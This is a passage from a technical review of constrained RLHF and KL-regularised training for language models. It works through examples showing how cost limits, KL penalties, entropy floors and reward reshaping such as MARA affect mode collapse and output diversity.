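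*ReLOAD* (2023), which proposes a way to stabilise these methods, notes that limits near either end of the possible range seldom cause oscillation, because one objective then dominates the other. The three-behaviour example shows a related pattern. With a budget of 0.2, λ rises past 0.125, the policy becomes all B at a cost of exactly 0.2, and λ stops moving. Training is stable at this budget because the optimum is fully collapsed, but it oscillates at a budget of 0.6 because the optimum is a mixture.

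Varied prompts can also stabilise training without keeping behaviour diverse. If A's advantage differs across 10,000 prompts, each prompt switches behaviour at its own critical value of λ, so a small change in λ affects only a few of them. Both λ and the overall policy can then nearly settle, but the policy still gives almost every prompt a single behaviour.

### How a KL penalty smooths the switch

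Most language-model versions also subtract β × KL(π ‖ π₀) from the Lagrangian. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) shows that each λ then has exactly one best policy, obtained by multiplying each base share by exp((reward − λ × cost)/β) and rescaling the total to one. As λ rises, this policy changes gradually, and its expected cost falls at a rate equal to the variance of the cost under that policy divided by β. A weaker KL penalty therefore makes expected cost more sensitive to λ.

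The table gives A's share in the example at several prices.

| Multiplier λ | No KL penalty | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| 0.15 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.47 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.29 |

With β = 0.1, the policy meets the budget of 0.6 at λ ≈ 0.186, where the shares of A, B and C are 0.502, 0.489 and 0.009. Training can now settle on this mixture if the multiplier's step size is small enough. If the policy step is exact, the limit near the solution is about 1.2. It falls to 0.125 at β = 0.01 and to about 0.00125 at β = 0.0001, the weight NVIDIA used in its run without cost limits. With larger steps, the policy again swings between mostly A and mostly B.

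### Guarantees for the final model

Classical guarantees for multiplier methods apply to the average over training. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) gives a typical one, for an algorithm that returns a policy chosen uniformly at random from all the policies it trained. If those policies alternate between showing only behaviour A and showing only behaviour B, deploying a single randomly chosen policy gives a collapsed model, even though choosing a new one for every query would give an even mixture.

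*Last-iterate* results are stronger because they concern the model at the end of training. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) proves that a method with added regularisation converges and that an *optimistic* method converges faster. An optimistic method predicts the next step and uses the prediction to correct the current one, which reduces the circling.

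Li and colleagues apply optimistic updates to constrained RLHF and illustrate them with an example that has two possible answers. The first answer has a reward of 1 and the second has a reward of 0, but the model may give the first a probability of at most 0.3. The base model already gives it a probability of 0.3, so the base model is the optimum. With β = 0.05 and both step sizes at 0.6, the standard updates oscillate without converging, while the optimistic ones converge. A linear approximation around the optimum suggests that the standard updates would also converge if the multiplier's step size were below about 0.24.

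The theorem covers optimistic updates made directly to the probabilities, with exact expectations. It bounds the sum of KL(π* ‖ π), where π* is the constrained optimum, and the squared error in the multipliers. This bound shrinks by a constant factor per step. Because π* comes first in the divergence, a policy that converges this way must keep some probability on every behaviour that the optimum uses.

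The theorem assumes that rewards are bounded, that some policy meets every limit with room to spare, and that the base model gives every possible answer at least some minimum probability. A softmax model formally satisfies this last assumption if answers have a maximum length, but the minimum probability for a 500-token answer is extremely small. For neural networks, Li and colleagues also assume that similar weights give similar log-probabilities and that each update has a bounded error. The method is then guaranteed to converge only to a region around the optimum, whose size depends on the update error and on that minimum probability.

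Latham and Moharrami study the case of one constraint, a finite set of possible answers, and exactly computed expectations. After T updates to the multiplier, the final policy violates the constraint by at most a term for errors in the learned rewards plus a term that shrinks like 1/T. They stress that this bound applies to an average over prompts and does not guarantee anything about an individual prompt or response.

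In *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) analyse projected gradient steps for a broad class of two-sided problems that includes constrained RL. Their convergence theorem for this method requires the objective to be strongly concave in the opposing variable, which in constrained RL is the multiplier λ. The ordinary Lagrangian is linear in λ, so the theorem does not cover the standard constrained problem. They tested the method on safety training for a 70-million-parameter model, but tracked only the combined objective, so their results do not show reward and cost separately.

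None of these theorems bounds the top share. They concern whether training reaches the constrained optimum, and that optimum may itself be concentrated.

### Alignment runs with cost limits

Much of the experimental work builds on Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2024. It uses one learned model's helpfulness score as the reward and another's harmfulness score as the cost. PPO then maximises the Lagrangian while λ adapts. Later experiments often reuse its scoring models and its preference dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF.

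Li and colleagues used both the standard and optimistic methods to fine-tune Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter instruction-following model, on about 27,000 prompts. They chose large step sizes, including 0.5 for the multiplier, to make the standard method unstable. The optimistic method ended within the safety limit with competitive reward, while the standard method ended with worse safety. The optimistic method also scored higher on both helpfulness and safety in a separate evaluation. The run is good evidence that optimistic updates remain stable with large steps, but it does not show that the standard method fails at ordinary settings.

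Du and colleagues use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. They train first on helpfulness preferences, then on harmfulness preferences with a multiplier λ. Their experiments differ from the algorithm in their theorem. One version keeps λ fixed, and the other takes a model trained with fixed λ and trains it for 20 more steps while λ adapts. In the adaptive run, λ rose while the model was over the limit and fell once it was under.

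They also varied the cost limit in the adaptive version. The scores come from the Safe RLHF scoring models, and higher is better for both.

| Cost limit | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 2.47 | −12.34 |
| 1.495 | −3.05 | −9.96 |
| 1.5 | −4.54 | −4.26 |
| 1.6 | −5.63 | 1.66 |

Raising the limit from 1.495 to 1.5 improved helpfulness by 5.7 points. A jump between two dominant behaviours or chance differences between short training runs could produce such a sharp change. Du and colleagues chose 1.495, but both scores at that setting are far below the 10.60 and 0.14 they list for a fixed λ of 3. This is hard to reconcile with their main comparison, which favours the adaptive version.

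Latham and Moharrami report the clearest figures on constraint violation, though their experiment generated no text. For each of about 74,000 training comparisons, the policy only divided probability between two existing responses. The starting shares were based on Alpaca-7B's likelihoods. They maximised a learned safety score while requiring helpfulness to close 70% of the gap between the starting policy and the most helpful choice. The average shortfall in helpfulness fell from 0.2394 to 0.0006 on the training data and to zero on the test data. The safety score on the training data rose from −1.90 to −1.60.

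The experiment does not directly test the paper's last-iterate theorem, because the final policy used the average of λ over training. The experiment also used an adaptive step size much larger than the basic one from the theory, which is β divided by the square of the largest possible reward and would have been about 0.00002.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, drop the adaptive multiplier. They object that its guarantee holds only on average over training and that nobody can usefully average the parameters of a large model. Their objective is instead

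expected reward − λ × max(0, expected cost − budget),

with λ fixed. Unlike the Lagrangian, this gives no credit for staying under budget. In the example, any λ above 0.125 makes the even mixture of A and B the unique best policy, because every further increase in A's share incurs more penalty than it earns in reward. The objective therefore avoids the flip from all A to all B that a fixed price on the whole cost produces. The limit still applies to an average, however, so across many prompts the best policy can again give each prompt a single behaviour.

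Pandit and colleagues prove that the violation is at most ε if λ is at least the maximum reward divided by ε. In practice they use a moderate λ chosen by experiment. Human evaluators compared the resulting model with the Safe RLHF model on 1,172 prompts. Counting ties as half a win, the new model's win rates were 59% for harmlessness and 54% for helpfulness. On 120 prompts designed to defeat safety training, Pandit and colleagues' cost model rated 14 of the new model's responses unsafe, compared with 98 for Safe RLHF. They had replaced both the cost model and the multiplier, so these results do not isolate the effect of the new penalty.

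### Refusals and output diversity

In safety training, the lowest-cost behaviour may be refusal, and a single cost limit never rules out the lowest-cost behaviour. Du and colleagues give a model that refuses harmful questions as an example of a policy that meets the limit. A helpfulness score may not reveal a drift towards refusals. When they asked GPT-4 to rate the models, helpfulness and harmlessness rose together, perhaps because GPT-4 tends to rate safer answers to sensitive questions as more helpful.

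Pandit and colleagues measured refusals with XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that mixes harmful requests with harmless ones containing alarming words. Their model gave 191 correct refusals and 225 correct non-refusals, as judged by humans, against 179 and 221 for Safe RLHF. It refused more of the harmful requests without refusing more of the harmless ones. The comparison did not include the model from before constrained training, so it cannot show whether either method increased unnecessary refusals.

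The Safe RLHF cost model scored the same responses very differently, giving the new model only 51 correct refusals and 86 correct non-refusals. It even rated one reply as unsafe that declined to help and called social engineering "dangerous and unethical". A limit based on this cost model may push a policy away from certain words as well as from harm. This matters for the experiments of Li and Du and their colleagues, which used cost models from the Safe RLHF release.

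*Every Sample Counts* (2026) looks at refusals on safe and unsafe prompts separately, though it uses supervised fine-tuning rather than RL. It sets a limit on each training example instead of on the average. A fixed penalty, equal for both kinds of prompt, suppressed refusals too much on safe prompts and too little on unsafe ones. With per-example limits, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model reached a 99.8% refusal rate and a 45% win rate against the base model in an instruction-following test. Near-total refusal was the aim here, so a high top share is not always a fault.

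None of these experiments measured the diversity of tokens, whole outputs or behaviours. They therefore cannot distinguish a model that mixes A and B on every prompt from one that always gives A on half the prompts and B on the rest, since both can have the same average reward and cost. They also cannot show whether a cost limit preserves more of the base model's variety than training without one. Both comparisons would require many samples per prompt, and samples from several checkpoints would also reveal any switching between behaviours during training.

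## Theorems on KL limits and entropy floors: how much concentration they permit

Unlike limits on expected cost, KL limits and entropy floors have curved boundaries, so the best policy usually gives every behaviour some probability. That probability can be as small as one in 10²², and the top behaviour can still have a share above 99.99%. The size of the limit determines how much concentration it permits. Several papers nevertheless treat the positive probabilities as proof that KL regularisation prevents collapse.

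### The best policy under a KL penalty

For the usual RLHF objective, expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀), Latham and Moharrami's formula for the best policy loses its cost term and becomes

π_β(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all outputs y and makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the *tilted* policy. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it by setting the derivatives of the objective to zero. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a shorter proof. Putting the formula for π_β into the definition of KL divergence gives

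KL(π ‖ π_β) = KL(π ‖ π₀) − (expected reward of π)/β + ln Z.

Multiplying by β and rearranging gives

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀) = β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π_β).

The term β ln Z is the same for every policy, and KL(π ‖ π_β) is zero only when π equals π_β. The tilted policy is therefore the unique optimum.

The identity also applies when the network cannot represent the tilted policy π_β exactly. The best policy it can represent is the one with the smallest KL(π ‖ π_β), which is the KL projection of π_β onto the set of representable policies. In this sense, training with a KL penalty is already a projection, but the set depends on the network's architecture, and the developer has not chosen that set to preserve variety.

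The formula gives these policies for behaviours A, B and C, which have base shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5.

| β | A | B | C | KL from base (nats) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.560 | 0.304 | 0.136 | 0.015 | 0.902 |
| 0.1 | 0.817 | 0.180 | 0.002 | 0.300 | 0.981 |
| 0.01 | 0.99997 | 0.00003 | 8 × 10⁻²³ | 0.693 | 1.000 |

At β = 0.1, A has about 82% of the probability, and at β = 0.01 it has over 99.99%.

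If A and B instead both earned 1.0, the exponential would multiply both by the same factor, so they would keep their base ratio of 5 to 3 at every β, and A's share could not exceed 0.625. Every mixture of tied answers earns the same plain reward, but only one maximises the reward with the KL penalty included. Dymetman shows that, for pass-or-fail rewards, the tilted policy approaches the filtered model, which is the base model conditioned on being correct, as β approaches zero.

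### A fixed radius and a fixed price

A hard limit replaces the penalty with the constraint KL(π ‖ π₀) ≤ R. The policies that satisfy it form a *KL ball* of radius R around the base model. The policy that maximises reward inside the ball is again a tilted one, with a Lagrange multiplier in place of β. In the example, the tilted policy's KL divergence rises from 0 towards ln 2 ≈ 0.693 as β falls from infinity towards zero. Each radius between 0 and ln 2 corresponds to exactly one β, and a radius of 0.30 corresponds to β ≈ 0.1. At a radius of ln 2 or more, the limit has no effect on the optimum, because the ball contains the policy that always produces A.

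The correspondence depends on the rewards, so a fixed β does not fix the radius. Suppose β stays at 0.1 and every reward doubles. The best policy then gives A 92% instead of 82%, and its KL divergence rises from 0.30 to 0.46. If the radius is instead fixed at 0.30, doubling the rewards leaves the best policy unchanged, and the matching β doubles to 0.2.

Early RLHF work came closer to a fixed radius than current practice does. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* describes a controller that multiplies β by (1 + 0.1e), where e is positive when the measured KL divergence is above a target and negative when below. Runs with different random seeds then end at about the same KL divergence. Developers later went back to a small constant β, and many RLVR recipes have no KL term.

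A KL limit, like a cap on the top share, protects each prompt only if it applies to each prompt separately. Total collapse onto a behaviour with a base share of 5% gives a KL divergence of 3.0 nats, so an average limit of 0.3 nats permits such collapse on a tenth of the prompts if the model stays unchanged on the rest.

### What a KL ball permits

The policy that always produces a single output y has a KL divergence of −ln π₀(y) from the base model. A ball therefore contains total collapse onto y exactly when −ln π₀(y) is within the radius. The same formula covers a behaviour with base share p, since the cheapest way to produce only that behaviour is to keep the base model's relative probabilities within it. Raising the behaviour's share from p to q costs at least

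q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

A behaviour with a base share of 5% can therefore reach 95% at a KL radius of 2.65 nats and 100% at 3.0 nats. The table gives the largest share a behaviour can reach at several radii.

| Base share | R = 0.1 | R = 0.5 | R = 1 | R = 2 | R = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 72% | 95% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 17% | 38% | 56% | 82% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 3.7% | 13% | 22% | 39% | 53% |

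The larger a behaviour's share under the base model, the larger the share it can reach within the ball. The highest top share that the ball permits, T(F), therefore depends on the base model's most common behaviour. T(F) is below one only if R is less than −ln of that behaviour's base share. This limit is 0.69 nats in the example, where the base share is 0.5, and 0.05 nats on a prompt where it is 0.95. A single radius for all prompts therefore gives the least protection where the base model is already the least varied.

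The best policy may be less concentrated than the ball allows. A radius of 0.30 permits an A share of up to 87%, but the best policy at that radius gives A only 82%. To reach 87%, a policy has to keep B and C in their base ratio of 3 to 2, and it gets more reward by moving a little of A's share and nearly all of C's to B.

### Why grouping outputs lowers the KL divergence

Training code measures KL divergence between distributions over whole outputs, while the question here concerns behaviours. The two are related by an exact sum:

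KL over outputs = KL over behaviours + Σ π(b) × KL within behaviour b.

The last part measures how differently the two models word each behaviour. It is never negative, so grouping outputs into behaviours can lower the KL divergence but never raise it. If behaviour A has two wordings, each with base probability 0.25, a policy that always uses one of them has a KL divergence from the base model of ln 4 ≈ 1.39 nats, measured over outputs. Half of that, 0.69 nats, comes from always producing A, and the other half from always wording it the same way.

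If the KL divergence over outputs is at most R, the divergence over behaviours is also at most R, so the table applies. But collapsing onto one behaviour can require far less divergence than collapsing onto one text. Any one 500-token solution might have a base probability of e⁻²⁰⁰, so always writing that text would require a divergence of 200 nats. Always using its solution method would require only 3.0 nats if the base model uses the method 5% of the time.

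Small per-token divergences also add up over long answers. An average of 0.01 nats per token over 500 tokens is enough for the policy to collapse completely onto a behaviour that the base model produces 0.7% of the time.

### What an entropy floor permits

An entropy floor permits every policy whose entropy is at least some value. Over N possible outputs, the most concentrated policy that meets the floor gives one output a share q and spreads the rest evenly over the other N − 1. Its entropy is

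−q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q) + (1 − q) ln(N − 1).

The last term grows with N, so a long tail of rare outputs can meet the floor. With 1,000 outputs, a floor of 1 nat allows the most likely output to have a probability of about 90%.

| Possible outputs | Highest top share with a floor of 1 nat | Floor that holds the top share to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 0.95 nats |
| 1,000 | 90% | 3.44 nats |
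| 1,000,000 | 94% | 6.20 nats |

Raising the floor tightens the bound but also excludes some varied policies. For example, a floor of 3.44 nats rules out an even split among 30 of the 1,000 outputs, which has an entropy of 3.40 nats and a top share of only 3.3%. A cap on the top share would permit that policy.

A floor on output entropy may not limit concentration on one behaviour at all, because a model that always produces that behaviour can meet the floor by varying its wording.

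Many developers add an entropy bonus to the reward instead of imposing a floor. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, derive the best policy for a bonus of weight η without a KL penalty. It is proportional to exp(r(y)/η), so the base probabilities drop out. In the example, η = 0.1 gives A 73% and η = 0.01 gives it more than 99.99%, much as the KL penalty does. With both terms, the best policy is proportional to

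π₀(y)^(β/(β + η)) × exp(r(y)/(β + η)).

The bonus flattens the base model's preferences, and the sum of the two weights determines how strongly reward differences count.

### Proofs that rest on full support

A policy has *full support* if it gives every possible output a probability above zero. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, use this property to argue that regularisation prevents mode collapse. They train a generator that writes faulty reasoning steps against a reward model that tries to detect them, with a KL penalty and an entropy bonus in each objective. In an appendix, they derive the tilted policy and observe that a positive base probability times an exponential is positive. They conclude that the generator "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution".

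The proof is correct if "low-support" means that some outputs have a probability of exactly zero. But it doesn't set a minimum probability above zero. At β = 0.01 in the example, the best policy produces B about once in 37,000 answers and C about once in 10²² answers. The policy has full support, but in practice C would never appear in samples from it. Juneja and colleagues note in a remark after the proof that the policy concentrates on the highest-value outputs as the penalty's weight approaches zero.

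Softmax policies have full support even without a KL penalty. The penalty moves the optimum away from the corner of the probability simplex, so a softmax policy can reach it with finite logits. The distance from the corner depends on β.

Experience with protein design fits this reading. In *ProteinZero*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) train models to propose amino-acid sequences that fold into a given structure. They report that the models converged on a narrow set of solutions despite a KL penalty in the objective, so they added a separate term that rewards differences between the model's internal representations of the sequences it proposes.

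A related theorem relies on the size of the KL penalty for collapse instead of full support. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) covers training without known answers, where a solution earns a reward if its answer matches the majority answer among the samples. The method excludes the answer's tokens from both the reward gradient and the KL penalty, so the model can only make its answers agree by changing its reasoning. The proof assumes that collapsed reasoning differs from the base model's at a constant fraction of positions. The KL penalty then grows at least in proportion to the length of the reasoning, which the paper treats as enough to prevent collapse.

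The assumption excludes the kind of collapse that requires the least KL divergence. Suppose a model always uses a method that the base model uses 5% of the time, and otherwise writes as the base model would when using it. Its total KL divergence from the base model is 3.0 nats, whether the solution has 50 tokens or 5,000. Most of that divergence comes from the few tokens that select the method. Even when the divergence does grow with length, a large enough reward divided by β can outweigh it, so a KL penalty may not prevent collapse.

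*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen et al., 2025) studies a model that finds paths through a graph by choosing one node at a time, with a reward of 1 for a valid path. At any stable point of training with a KL penalty of weight λ, a next node's probability is either zero or proportional to its base probability times exp(v/λ), where v is the chance that choosing it leads to a valid path. The paper concludes that the penalty preserves some of the base model's diversity if that model is reasonably capable, but lowers training accuracy. Since v lies between 0 and 1, the penalty keeps the ratio between two nonzero node probabilities within a factor of exp(1/λ) of its base value, but that factor is already about 22,000 at λ = 0.1.

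### Why the best policy is concentrated

GX-Chen and colleagues ask whether the objective has a diverse solution in the first place. They compare two outputs under the tilted policy, which removes Z:

ln(π_β(y₁)/π_β(y₂)) = ln(π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂)) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β.

If two outputs have the same base probability, the ratio of their probabilities under the optimal policy grows exponentially with the difference in their rewards, for a fixed β. The paper gives the example of a reward difference of 0.1 at β = 0.001, which it describes as a commonly used value. The better output becomes e¹⁰⁰, or more than 10⁴³, times as likely as the other. A perfect optimiser with unlimited data would therefore produce a nearly deterministic policy, and better training would bring the model closer to it.

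If two outputs have equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the base model at any β. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure too, because they call a policy multimodal only if all high-reward outputs have high probability. By that standard, a base model that prefers one correct answer to another by 1,000 to 1 stays collapsed after training. Measured by top share, however, training hasn't worsened the imbalance between the correct answers, so their argument that collapse follows from the objective is strongest when rewards are unequal.

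When one output has a higher reward and the other a higher base probability, their relative probability depends on β. In one simulation, two good outputs had rewards of 0.75 and 1.0 and base log-probabilities of about −4.05 and −5.95. The formula predicts equal shares at β = 0.25/1.90 ≈ 0.132, and the more likely output switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. At β = 0.01, the output with the lower reward would be about 10¹⁰ times less likely than the other. A developer who wanted both outputs would have to choose β for this pair, and another prompt would need a different value.

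A small majority in human preferences can produce the same effect. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) considers a choice between two answers. The standard reward model in RLHF makes the difference in their rewards equal to the log-odds that people prefer the first, so the best policy raises the preference odds to the power 1/β. If 60% of people prefer the first answer and the base model is neutral, β = 0.1 turns odds of 1.5 to 1 into 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. The second answer, which 40% of people prefer, would then appear less than 2% of the time.

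A strong base preference can cause the opposite error. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) considers the case β = 1, where the best policy multiplies the base shares by the preference shares. If the base model favours the first answer by 99 to 1 and people favour the second by 9 to 1, the best policy still gives the first answer 92% of the time. The paper calls the extreme form of this *preference collapse* and reports it in experiments with the open-weight models Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. It also argues that the problem persists for any *f-divergence*, a family of measures that includes KL divergence in both orders.

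Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, turn the concentration result into a general theorem. They define a strategy as a group of answers that training tends to reinforce together. For any ε above zero, the best strategy's share is at least 1 − ε once its reward lead over the next best, divided by β, passes a finite threshold. The theorem covers KL divergence and Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric alternative. For the usual penalty, the tilted formula gives a sufficient threshold of

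ln((1 − p)(1 − ε) / (pε)),

where p is the best strategy's base share. With p = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, this is about 4.6. A's lead of 0.1 then guarantees it at least 99% for any β below about 0.022.

The same formula shows how large β would have to be to prevent concentration. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, a behaviour with base share p can reach at most

p exp(1/β) / (p exp(1/β) + 1 − p).

To keep a behaviour with a base share of 50% below 90% for any such rewards, β must be at least 0.46. That is several hundred times the 0.001 mentioned above. A penalty that strong would also stop the model from dropping many bad answers.

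The two sets of results are therefore consistent. A KL penalty with positive β gives the best policy full support, but a small β still gives nearly all the probability to one behaviour when rewards differ. Full support only establishes that the top share is less than one, so the top share can still exceed 0.99 or any other threshold below one fixed in advance.

A limited network can make the concentration worse. Dymetman compares two policies in an example with five possible outputs, three of them correct. The first is correct 93% of the time and puts at most 41% of its probability on any one output. The second is correct 98% of the time but puts 88% on one output. Their KL divergences from the base model are 0.44 and 1.22 nats, so the second policy scores higher on the penalised objective once β falls below about 0.064. If a network cannot represent a policy that is both varied and fully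 correct, lowering β can push it towards a few reliable outputs, even when all correct answers earn the same reward.

### Reversing the order of the KL divergence

The *reverse* KL is KL(π ‖ π₀), and the *forward* KL is KL(π₀ ‖ π). A common view is that reverse KL is mode-seeking, favouring a policy that covers one peak of a distribution well, and forward KL is mass-covering, favouring a policy that covers all the peaks. For this reason, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose other divergences as a remedy for lost diversity in RLVR. *Beyond Mode Collapse* attributes the lost diversity to reverse KL and trains the model with an approximation to forward KL.

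GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this view does not carry over to a KL penalty on rewards. The mode-seeking and mass-covering patterns appear when the policy is too simple to match its target. A flexible policy can match the target under either order, and then the shape of the target matters most. Replacing the usual penalty with β × KL(π₀ ‖ π) changes the target to

π(y) = β π₀(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

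where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. They also prove that the gradient of this objective is not, in general, the gradient of a forward KL towards any fixed target. Adding a forward-KL penalty is therefore a different procedure from minimising the forward KL to a chosen varied distribution. *Beyond Mode Collapse* attempts the latter, with a target built from a group of sampled answers, so the result of GX-Chen and colleagues does not refute it.

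The two penalties give similar policies in the example when β is large and different ones when it is small.

| β | A, reverse KL | A, forward KL | C, reverse KL | C, forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.560 | 0.557 | 0.136 | 0.143 |
| 0.1 | 0.817 | 0.782 | 0.002 | 0.035 |
| 0.01 | 0.99997 | 0.968 | 8 × 10⁻²³ | 0.004 |

At β = 0.01, forward KL keeps far more of C than reverse KL does, but A still has 97%. The share of everything except the best behaviour is at most β × (1 − p) divided by the best behaviour's reward lead. This share shrinks in proportion to β, whereas under reverse KL it shrinks exponentially as β falls. Forward KL therefore delays concentration considerably but doesn't prevent it, and at β = 0.001 A's share is 99.7%.

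Unlike a hard limit on reverse KL, a hard limit on forward KL prevents total collapse at every finite radius, because the forward KL of a fully collapsed policy is infinite. It can still allow heavy concentration. In the example, a forward radius of 0.69 nats around the base model lets A's share reach 93%, compared with 100% at the same reverse radius, and a forward radius of 3 nats lets it reach 99.9%.

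### MARA: changing the target

Since the target determines which policy perfect training would produce, GX-Chen and colleagues change the rewards to produce a more even target. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), works on each batch of sampled answers:

1. Choose a threshold τ for an acceptable reward.
2. Among the acceptable answers, pick the one with the highest base probability as the anchor z.
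3. Replace the reward of every acceptable answer y with r(z) + β(ln π₀(z) − ln π₀(y)).
4. Leave the other rewards unchanged and train as usual.

The correction gives a larger bonus to acceptable answers that are less likely under the base model. In the tilted formula, it cancels the base probability exactly, so every acceptable answer has the same weight, π₀(z) exp(r(z)/β). In the example, with τ = 0.9 and β = 0.1, A is the anchor, so its reward stays at 1.0, and B's rises from 0.9 to 1.051. The best policy becomes about 0.499 A, 0.499 B and 0.001 C, and lowering β no longer favours A over B.

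This evenness applies to outputs, which may not be the same as behaviours. If behaviour A has nine acceptable wordings and behaviour B has one, a policy uniform over acceptable texts gives A 90% of the probability. MARA also removes the base model's influence within the acceptable set. An odd text that the reward model wrongly accepts gets the same target probability as a natural one, so MARA depends more on an accurate reward than an ordinary KL penalty does.

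Other methods change different parts of the objective. *SAGE* (2026) reshapes the reference distribution with a guide function. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides each reward by the current probability of its outcome. It argues that this rescaling removes the pressure towards collapse, whereas a KL penalty only opposes that pressure and needs careful tuning.

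GX-Chen and colleagues first tested MARA on a task with two correct answers. They asked Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 uniformly at random, and gave a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the runs with ordinary KL penalties collapsed onto a single number. Most of these runs chose 1, which the base model also favoured. With MARA, many runs learned to produce both numbers almost equally often, with no loss of correctness. This held for both forward and reverse KL.

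The target does not fully explain the collapse in the ordinary runs. Both numbers earned the same reward, so the best policy, which is the target, would have kept the base model's ratio between them. A run that collapsed onto 2 ended on the number the base model made less likely, so sampling and the course of training must account for at least part of the collapse. MARA may help because its bonus, combined with the KL penalty, keeps pulling the two numbers towards equal shares during training.

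In a second experiment, they used a learned reward model to train Qwen3-1.7B on 10,000 user prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations. They tested it on prompts chosen to have many good answers, sampled ten answers per prompt, and scored quality with a different reward model. RLOO is a policy-gradient method like GRPO. Neither baseline uses MARA. The last column gives an estimate of how many of the ten answers differed in substance.

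| Model | Test reward | Variety of wording | Semantic diversity | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.166 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.317 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.280 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.451 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.604 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA scored highest on test reward, variety of wording and distinct answers, but it did not restore the base model's semantic diversity, measured from the average distance between answer embeddings. The standard errors for distinct answers are about 0.25, so the reverse-KL version is indistinguishable from the base model on that measure. The forward-KL version's lead over RLOO is about twice its standard error, which is suggestive for a single experiment.

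The last experiment generated candidate drug molecules with a budget of 10,000 reward evaluations. The baseline was REINVENT, an established RL method for molecular design. Each figure is an average over five random seeds. The SYNTH task rewards predicted binding to a target protein and ease of synthesis. The ALL-AMIDE task also requires every step of the synthesis to use one common type of reaction.

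| Task and reward threshold | Unique molecules, REINVENT | Unique molecules, MARA | Structural clusters, REINVENT | Structural clusters, MARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYNTH, 0.80 | 6,569 | 6,834 | 67 | 59 |
| SYNTH, 0.85 | 1,614 | 1,796 | 7 | 6 |
| ALL-AMIDE, 0.80 | 5,433 | 5,635 | 35 | 36 |
| ALL-AMIDE, 0.85 | 1,098 | 1,235 | 8 | 8 |

MARA found 4% to 12% more molecules above the threshold, but they were no more varied in overall structure. This might be expected, because MARA evens out individual outputs without any information about which ones are alike. The gain in yield may depend on tuning. With another value of its parameter sigma, REINVENT found 1,488 molecules on ALL-AMIDE at the 0.85 threshold, more than MARA found there at any of the three values tested.

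## Projecting the base model onto the set of acceptable outputs

A developer can also use projection without maximising reward. They use the reward, or an automatic check, only to define the feasible set of policies, and then choose the policy in that set closest to the base model. Because the developer does not maximise reward within the set, one acceptable answer cannot displace another just by having a slightly higher reward.

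### The filtered model

Suppose a check accepts some outputs and rejects the rest, and let V be the probability that the base model's output is acceptable. The feasible set contains every policy that produces only acceptable outputs. One of its members is the *filtered model*, the base model conditioned on its output being acceptable:

π*(y) = π₀(y) / V for acceptable outputs, and 0 for all others.

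For any policy π in the set, replacing π₀(y) with V × π*(y) in the definition of KL divergence gives

KL(π ‖ π₀) = KL(π ‖ π*) + ln(1/V).

The last term is the same for every policy in the set, and KL(π ‖ π*) is zero only when π equals π*. Dymetman uses this argument to show that the filtered model, π*, is the I-projection of the base model onto the set. Its KL divergence from the base model is ln(1/V).

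In the running example, if the check accepts behaviours A and B and rejects C, then V is 0.8 and the filtered model produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.625, 0.375 and 0. Its distance from the base model is 0.22 nats. A and B keep their base ratio of 5 to 3 because filtering multiplies the probability of every acceptable output by the same factor, 1/V.

Filtering therefore preserves any imbalance the base model has among acceptable outputs. The most common acceptable behaviour can still become much more probable, because rejected outputs no longer take up any probability. Suppose the base model is right 1% of the time and gets 90% of its correct answers by one method. The filtered model then uses that method 90% of the time.

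Filtering preserves the base model's odds between individual acceptable outputs, but not always between behaviours. It multiplies each behaviour's share by that behaviour's acceptance rate divided by V. If a model uses two methods equally often, and one succeeds 80% of the time and the other 20%, the filtered model uses them in a ratio of 4 to 1. Most developers would want that shift, but it makes the mix of methods less even.

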